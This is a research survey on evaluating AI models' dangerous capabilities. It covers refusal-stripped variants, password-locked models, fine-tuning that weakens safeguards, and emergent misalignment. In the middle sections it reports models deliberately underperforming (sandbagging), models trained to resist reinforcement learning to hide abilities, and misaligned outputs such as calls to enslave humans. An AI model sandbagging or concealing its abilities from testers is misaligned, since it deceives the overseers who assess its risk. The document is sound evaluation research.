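*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two conditions on open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. It measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and willingness with a separate set of harmful requests. Biology scores rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed those scores but greatly increased willingness. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered models complied with as many as 95%.

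The knowledge scores stayed steady partly because of how the test was designed. The multiple-choice questions were mostly harmless, and the researchers recorded which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. The public model and the refusal-free variant should score about the same on a test like this. Their scores can differ widely on open-ended questions about weapons, because the public model will refuse most of them.

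Removing a model's refusals can also damage the model. When Dombrowski and her colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another way of removing safeguards left quality about the same. A poorly made variant can therefore score too low for reasons unrelated to the dangerous subject, and an attacker with a better method would get better results than the testers did.

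The most direct evidence of what field-specific training adds beyond tools in a reasoning model comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Training on hacking challenges, which the model had never refused, changed its professional-level score by less than the margin of error. They had also trained the model to browse better, so the biology result does not cleanly separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

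This result favours the view that a refusal-free variant with good tools is nearly enough to show what a model can do, at least for a model like that one. Its hacking failures were mostly general, such as using time poorly and giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it heavily to work through long tasks. A model with less of that training may gain more from fine-tuning. The result is also over a year old and concerns only one model, so it is weak evidence for a rule about all closed models.

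Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, came closer to measuring C(A) for a user with a small budget. They allowed an imaginary attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and no outside help. The attacker started from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model for programming that is not a reasoning model, set up to solve hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The attacker could improve it in five ways:

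- run it again on the same puzzle
- let it take more steps in each run
- have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tune it on its own successful runs
- have it redesign the scaffold around it

The model initially solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions, improved on this by more than 40% within the budget. Part of that gain arises because the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, while the baseline allows only one. Fine-tuning also helped. After training on only 33 successful runs, the model did better on puzzles it had not seen, however many attempts it was allowed. But training longer on the same runs made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

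For an attacker with $36, fine-tuning was one of several useful options, and prompting was better. That ranking could change against a live system that locks an account after a few failed logins. The attacker can't keep retrying there and has to improve the model beforehand, which takes more computing power. A test that gives the model twelve attempts would overstate the danger to such a system. But allowing only one attempt would understate the danger to a file that the attacker can copy and work on at leisure.

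Evidence from other agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, suggests that the gap can be large even without training for a particular field. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in 2024 that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some of these tasks. This finding concerns elicitation in general, so it does not show how much of the difference would come from fine-tuning.

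### Drawing out an ability and teaching one

In the invented example, the model may already have had the ability and needed only a little training to show it, or the training that added 9 points may have taught it something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a score cannot distinguish the two. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it can get the same score before training as a model that lacks it, and more training data can raise the score in both cases.

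The difference affects who can exploit the model. Drawing out a dormant ability may take little data and little computing power, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a new one takes more information, and the cost is easier to predict. Donoway and her colleagues propose to measure how much information a model takes in from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss, which is roughly how surprised it is by the right answer, in bits. One then subtracts the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and adds up the differences:

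Excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.2. In the first model, the loss drops to 0.2 after only two examples, so the loss above its final level totals 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 bits. In the second, the loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, and the total is about 90 bits. The two models could have identical final scores, but the totals suggest that the first already had the ability and the second had to learn it. An early drop can also mean only that the model has learned how to format its answers, so a tester would have to rule that out. The paper develops the mathematics and works through toy models, but it does not by itself establish which of a frontier model's dangerous skills are dormant.

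The hacking study fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs. These held little the model could not already produce, so the training probably made its better attempts more frequent. Training can teach more if the attacker has outside material and a bigger budget. Davidson's survey includes a model fine-tuned on a carefully cleaned scientific dataset, using about 10% of the original training compute. The compute-equivalent gain was above 67 on mathematics benchmarks, but only about 5 on benchmarks for science and engineering more broadly. An evaluator with a few hundred examples and a few hours would not find out what training on that scale could add.

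Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. (Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.) If testers of a closed model don't know that prompt, they can miss a capability that an ordinary user, with no access to the weights, might find by luck or persistence. Testers could search for the prompt for months, but fine-tuning may let them find the capability without it. They would then be using training to estimate what prompting alone could reach.

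### Experiments with hidden abilities

Measuring how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities requires models with a hidden ability of known size, and few occur naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so a tester without the password would see only the weak answers. They then fine-tuned these models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. They tested programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and an artificial task with sequences of simple functions.

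When a task called for a long answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others too, in some cases even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. In the artificial task, fine-tuning also unlocked models that had been locked from the beginning of training, but it took two to four times as much data as for models locked late in training.

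The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but worse than they could with the password, however many examples the researchers supplied. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the evidence from a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to assess its knowledge of weapons and hacking.

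Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code, but did worse in mathematics. The weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad at mathematics that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution, so the training had almost nothing to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models: prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

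All these experiments tested abilities that researchers had locked. They show that fine-tuning is good at recovering abilities a model already has, but they provide little evidence about how much new biology a model could learn from a few hundred examples.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model hides its abilities in a test. Testing a variant that never refuses does not prevent this, because the model can answer every question and deliberately get some wrong.

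In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and a second team try to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but had odd habits meant to mislead the second team, such as frequent double negatives. Before the second team was allowed to train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

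Training against refusals almost eliminated them, but none of the models did better on the tests, and on most tasks the scores fell. The researchers tried other training settings after the game and still found no significant improvement. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter's, had restored hidden performance by the same general method. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies often used training data much closer to the subject of the test. If so, part of the improvement that seemed to come from removing reluctance came from training in the field being tested. A developer who makes one refusal-free variant for general use should not count on matching the earlier results.

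Training on the test task itself worked much better. A single correct demonstration was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full performance, but it had to come from the right task. One of the models underperformed only on hacking challenges, and demonstrations of other tasks did not change its hacking score. During the game, the second team ran out of time before it could train models on tasks that used tools, so it never caught that model.

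The researchers' later analysis of the same model shows how hard such results are to interpret. Giving the model the password raised its hacking score by 13 percentage points, but training it on one demonstration raised the score by about 35. The training evidently did more than undo the lock. Honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The second team mistook this for a sign of sandbagging. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

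A false accusation of this kind matters more to someone trying to catch a dishonest model than to someone estimating C(A), because a 10-point gain that a user could get from one demonstration counts towards the danger whether or not the model was concealing anything. But the gain has to reflect real ability. Most of the models learned to win nearly every game of noughts and crosses from one example, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence. Similarly, testers who fine-tune a model on biology questions too much like those in the test can mistake copied answers for ability in biology.

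Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that came to sandbag on its own. Jang and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the model resists training meant to draw out its ability. They used reasoning models and reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss. In one common form of this method, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model learns from that attempt. But if all eight fail in the same way, every score equals the average, so a model that never makes a good attempt learns nothing.

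Jang and colleagues trained models to follow strategies of this sort on tests of biosecurity and AI research. The models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while still performing well on unrelated tasks. To a tester, they would have appeared to lack any dangerous ability. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions, or adding random noise to their weights, could also reveal that they were underperforming deliberately.

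The researchers built this behaviour into the models, so the experiment is not evidence that released models do the same. But they also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back in this way when they have enough information about their training, and do so more often when they pick up that information indirectly from their surroundings. The researchers think these models already reason well enough to hold back but mostly lack the inclination.

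A careful tester would therefore make a refusal-free variant, give it good tools, fine-tune it on correct demonstrations from the field, and use reinforcement learning to go further. The demonstrations are the hard part, because someone has to write them or get them from a model that can already do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this may be impossible once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing it. That would leave only reinforcement learning, which Jang's models were able to resist.

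## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards and behaviour

A model can become more dangerous without learning anything new, as Dombrowski's altered models did. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals and change how it behaves on subjects the new training data didn't cover. A capability test would miss both changes. Neither would trigger the exception in OpenAI's footnote on versions it makes itself, because that exception depends on a significant increase in capability.

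### Refusals lost to harmless training

The best-known experiment on this is three years old and used models that are long out of date. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of instructions about images. Each model went through the data once. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

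| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The "before" figures for the same model differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

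The safeguards weakened considerably but did not disappear. Qi and colleagues also showed that deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals can be far more thorough. The weakening caused by harmless training data still matters, because the person doing the training has no reason to suspect it. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so an average over all 11 categories could look tolerable even if one category had become much worse. Training in larger steps, or on fewer examples at a time, generally weakened the safeguards more.

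One explanation for why training on recipes and essay tips affects refusals is that a model partly forgets its safety training as it learns new material. Another is that safety training changed little in the model to begin with. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, or word fragments, of an answer. If a refusal depends on how the answer opens, a small change to the opening may remove it.

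Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the content of the data or the mechanics of fine-tuning. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained their Llama model on answers it had written itself instead of the human ones. Harmful answers increased much less than after training on the human answers, and with the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer after the first pass. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content. This is a problem for the hospital-letter company, which is fine-tuning to get answers that the parent model would not have written.

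Screening the training data offers little protection against this loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety, and a filter for toxic content would not flag such examples.

Results on newer models are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. They measured each model's accuracy on its task, as a practitioner would, and also tested it with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model was on average less safe than its parent,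 and the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as theirs. Qwen3-4B became safer. It gave harmful answers to 27% of the prompts before fine-tuning, and its most accurate mathematics version gave them to 8.5%.

The researchers do not know why safety recovered. Fraser's models did not recover; their scores stayed high or got worse as training went on. The newer study does not show that developers have solved the problem, but it is a reason not to assume that every fine-tuned version is less safe than its parent.

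Medical models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The paper's explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* also cites a loss of safety in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

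### How much a single safety score can vary

Most of these studies compare a score before fine-tuning with a score afterwards. Fraser and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on factors that should not matter. They produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, saving one after each of five passes through the data. They ran each training setup five times, with a different random seed each time (a number that fixes the chance elements of training). They then tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and scored each checkpoint by the share of requests it fulfilled.

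Training on the human-written answers made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme example, a Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Repeating the test on the same model also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their parent models. The temperature, which controls the randomness of each answer, affected the Llama models but had no noticeable effect on the Mistral ones. Given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students in two runs, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in the first and wrote the abuse in the second.

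A gap of nine points is larger than the average rise of just under eight points in the *SafeGene* figures. Averaging over several model families should even out much of the random variation, but a developer who compares one parent with one fine-tuned version could find a rise of that size, or miss one, by chance.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. The hospital-letter company will run only one April model, so it can ignore what other seeds would have produced, but it needs to test that model several times, at whatever settings its staff can choose. A developer that fine-tunes a sample version to predict what customers will get has a harder job, because two customers with the same data and settings could end up with noticeably different models.

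The scoring method can also mislead testers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, its rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 7% to 36%. The training had made the model nearly useless outside multiple-choice tests. It often answered harmful requests with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice questions, and Llama Guard, the program that judged the answers, marked many of these letters as unsafe.

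Even when the answers were coherent, whether a model seemed safer after fine-tuning depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful prompts. Someone could therefore have chosen a test to show that fine-tuning was harmless, or that it was harmful. The researchers recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety, which would at least have caught the stray letters.

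### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing began to behave badly in general. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. The dataset held 6,000 such requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study from OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs are superior to humans and that humans "should be enslaved by AI", although nothing in the dataset resembled this.

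The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they kept the requests but trained the model on secure code, and it showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In the second, they kept the insecure code almost unchanged but had users ask for it for educational purposes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. The two insecure-code datasets differed in whether they implied that the supplier of the code was deceiving a customer or helping a student. Misalignment also depended on the number of different examples, with 500 producing little and 6,000 a great deal.

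*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, and adds that the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

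Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice, which is closer to what a professional customer might train on. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Correct answers did not cause misalignment, but wrong answers did in every field. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a company is also more likely to overlook them in its own data.

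Safety training did not prevent any of this, since a helpful-only GPT-4o ended up about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning on o3-mini, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers, also produced the effect.

When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Few honest companies would have that many errors in their data, though the researchers caution that these figures are not minimums. Training on ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The hospital-letter company seems unlikely to cause emergent misalignment on the scale of the experiments by accident. That is easier to imagine at a firm that generates its training data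 with another model and doesn't check it.

### How widespread the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 neutral sentence openings to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. The researchers compared an insecure version of every model with a secure one, so that the measured difference would exclude any general loss of safety from fine-tuning on code.

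The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in the variants built for programming.

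When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, however, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. This is partly unsurprising, because the test includes questions about human safety, where a model trained to endanger patients is partly repeating what it learned. Seven of the 12 also got worse on a separate test of truthfulness. Training on bad advice can also affect a small model's answers on other subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, but the model also gave bad answers to questions about everyday relationships.

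Larger models were more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. If that pattern holds for frontier models, where the problem matters most, experiments on small open models underestimate its severity. However, the code result depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and the researchers had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

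Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad advice about money, sport or medicine, and only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. This result is encouraging for companies that mix general material into their training data, but the models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters.

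*Position* (2026), a paper critical of the evidence in this field, trained models on harmless preferences and still classed some of their coherent answers as misaligned, 5.9% for one dataset and 4.5% for another. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Any unusual fine-tuning may cause a little misalignment, or the measure may count a few odd answers from any unusual model as misaligned. Either way, a rate of around 5% does little to show whether the training data was malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

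### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including nasty ones, and that bad training data makes one of these more prominent. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning to find features that had become more active. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

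The researchers then turned the persona feature up in the original GPT-4o, which made it misaligned, and down in the misaligned versions, which suppressed the bad behaviour. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. It also suggests that the effects of training spread because strengthening the persona is an easy way for training to make insecure code or bad advice more likely, and the same persona also produces talk of crime and domination.

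Later studies found much the same in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted individual features in four open models that had been behaving well and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents full of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did, which suggests that the format of the data matters as well as its subject.

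*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a shared subspace, present in the model before fine-tuning, carried emergent misalignment across four unrelated fields. Blocking this subspace throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence so far for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

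If the explanation is right, testers could check a fine-tuned model's internals as well as its answers. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still gave a score of zero. This check requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model the developer has to do it.

### Preserving and restoring safeguards

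The simplest way to preserve refusals is to mix examples of them into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the highest harm score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, no lower than with 250 and still about four times the original model's rate.

SafeLoRA, a more elaborate method, compares a model's weights before and after the developer's safety training and uses the difference to estimate where safety is stored. Where an adapter's changes depart too far from that difference, SafeLoRA brings them closer to it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how the method affects accuracy and harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, harmful answers fell by more than half, from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy dropped only from 68.5% to 67.8%. On science questions, the safest setting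 for the smallest Llama model cut harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0% but lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 46.3%. For Qwen3-8B on the same questions, the safest setting lowered accuracy by ten points and left the model slightly less safe. A company would have to test the method on its own model and task to know which result to expect.

The most encouraging result for closed models comes from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues used it to train GPT-4o-mini on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, and the fine-tuned versions were on average safer than the original model. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, but they could not see what those were. They also found that fine-tuned versions that refused most requests sometimes gave more toxic answers than the original model when they did comply, a problem that counting refusals alone would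 miss.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid emergent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused the effect, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, they kept 75% and 87%. When they trained on reckless medical advice, general misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping before it meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance. With GPT-4o, which they could train only through OpenAI's service, they cut the size of the training steps to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

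Stopping training early may conflict with protecting refusals, since Vishnubhotla's models were often least safe in the first two passes and recovered later. The two studies measured different harms after different training, so no one yet knows how often a company would face this conflict.

Researchers with access to the weights can also block selected internal directions during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that this reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model. Schreiber and Goldstein object that someone has to identify and interpret those directions again for every model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested an earlier intervention, pretraining on material about well-behaved AI, but all four of its models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

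Repairing a misaligned model at first seemed to take very little training. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also reported almost immediate recovery from a few good examples, but found that the length of the answers largely explained it. Once the lengths were evened out, the models again went through cycles of misalignment and recovery. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless examples only partly repaired a model that works with images.

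A repaired model can also pass a general test and still be misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies: diluting the bad data, training on harmless data afterwards, and "inoculation prompting", which alters the training data so that the bad behaviour does not spread. All three hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training material. To find it, a tester therefore has to know what the model was trained on and write similar prompts. For a customised model, that means seeing the customer's data.

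## Customised models whose weights stay private

A developer that keeps its weights private could test every customised model as thoroughly as it tested the parent. That takes time and specialists, so developers often rely on the parent's results instead. Whether this is justified depends on what they are using those results to establish.

A capability finding, such as a score of 55% on a set of biology questions, holds for a customised model that is about as good at biology as its parent. To release the parent, the developer also had to judge that this level of ability was acceptable with particular safeguards and users. That judgement applies to the customised model only if it has similar ability in the tested field, the same safeguards and the same users. If a change in any of these raises the risk, the developer has to make the case for release again, though it may be able to reuse the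 old score.

For example, OpenAI runs its evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, "on the base model, without system-level safeguards". "Base model" has a third meaning here, the model without the filters that normally surround it. If OpenAI later loosened the filters for some customers, the scores would still be valid, but any argument for release that relied on the filters would not.

### The same weights behind different safeguards

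On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". They therefore have the same underlying ability, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In Mythos, Anthropic relaxes some of the biology safeguards for approved life scientists, and it plans to do the same with the cyber safeguards for approved security specialists.

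Anthropic ran its tests for catastrophic risk on Mythos, which has fewer safeguards to interfere with them. The results also cover Fable, since adding a filter cannot make the weights more capable. Results that depend on Fable's safeguards don't carry over to Mythos. For example, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't rule out misuse by Mythos users, for whom Anthropic has removed some of those safeguards.

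Anthropic made the same kind of inference about the behaviour of the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It measured how often Mythos 5 deceived users or cooperated with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but the set-up around a model also affects its behaviour. For example, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the standing instructions include guidance on safety.

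Even with identical weights, questions remain about the tests, because Anthropic took some of the results from a different set of weights. One passage of its system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but the model still refused enough biology tasks to lower its scores. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier snapshot that did not refuse, and people who probed the model by hand generally used that snapshot too. This is hard to reconcile with the card's summary, which says that all the evaluations there used the final version.

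The discrepancy hardly matters for known biological weapons, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to give amateurs significant help. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The discrepancy could matter more for the higher threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of that threshold. The automated tests for it used the final version, but most of the evidence from human experts came from the earlier snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative.

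Models with identical weights can still get different scores. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses much more computing power on each answer. OpenAI (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could materially change the risk.

### Variants that developers train for a field

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access that OpenAI offered its cybersecurity customers in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with less restrictive filters. A smaller group, including organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less. In one example, a user asked for a known exploit to be run against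 a live target. GPT-5.5 with the less restrictive filters offered a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and broke into a test server.

The extra training changed the weights, but the preview was hardly more skilled than its parent model, GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, the preview scored 81.9% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. GPT-5.5's capability results would have been a fair guide to the preview's capabilities if testers had got past GPT-5.5's refusals.

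About six weeks later, OpenAI released the full version under the same name, calling it "more permissive and more capable", as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. Its CyberGym score was 85.6%, about four points above the parent's. But on ExploitGym, a test of exploitation, it scored 39.5% against 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The parent's results were therefore a roughly accurate guide in May but badly wrong by June, which someone who looked only at CyberGym might not have noticed.

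The largest published difference between GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, and its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was in how often they responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of these requests and Sol to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The version of Sol that defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue responded to 2%. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cyber risk but not Critical.

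GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test in which models find serious vulnerabilities, show that they can be exploited and write reports on them. OpenAI believes this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the lower score is not evidence that the model is less dangerous, since an attacker doesn't need a well-written report.

Google's cyber models are harder to classify. Popa and Flynn state in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) that Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its weights differ. With the same number of runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the cyber model found 55 distinct confirmed problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47. Google also used the cyber model to write a completely reliable exploit for a vulnerability in one of its own sensitive services.

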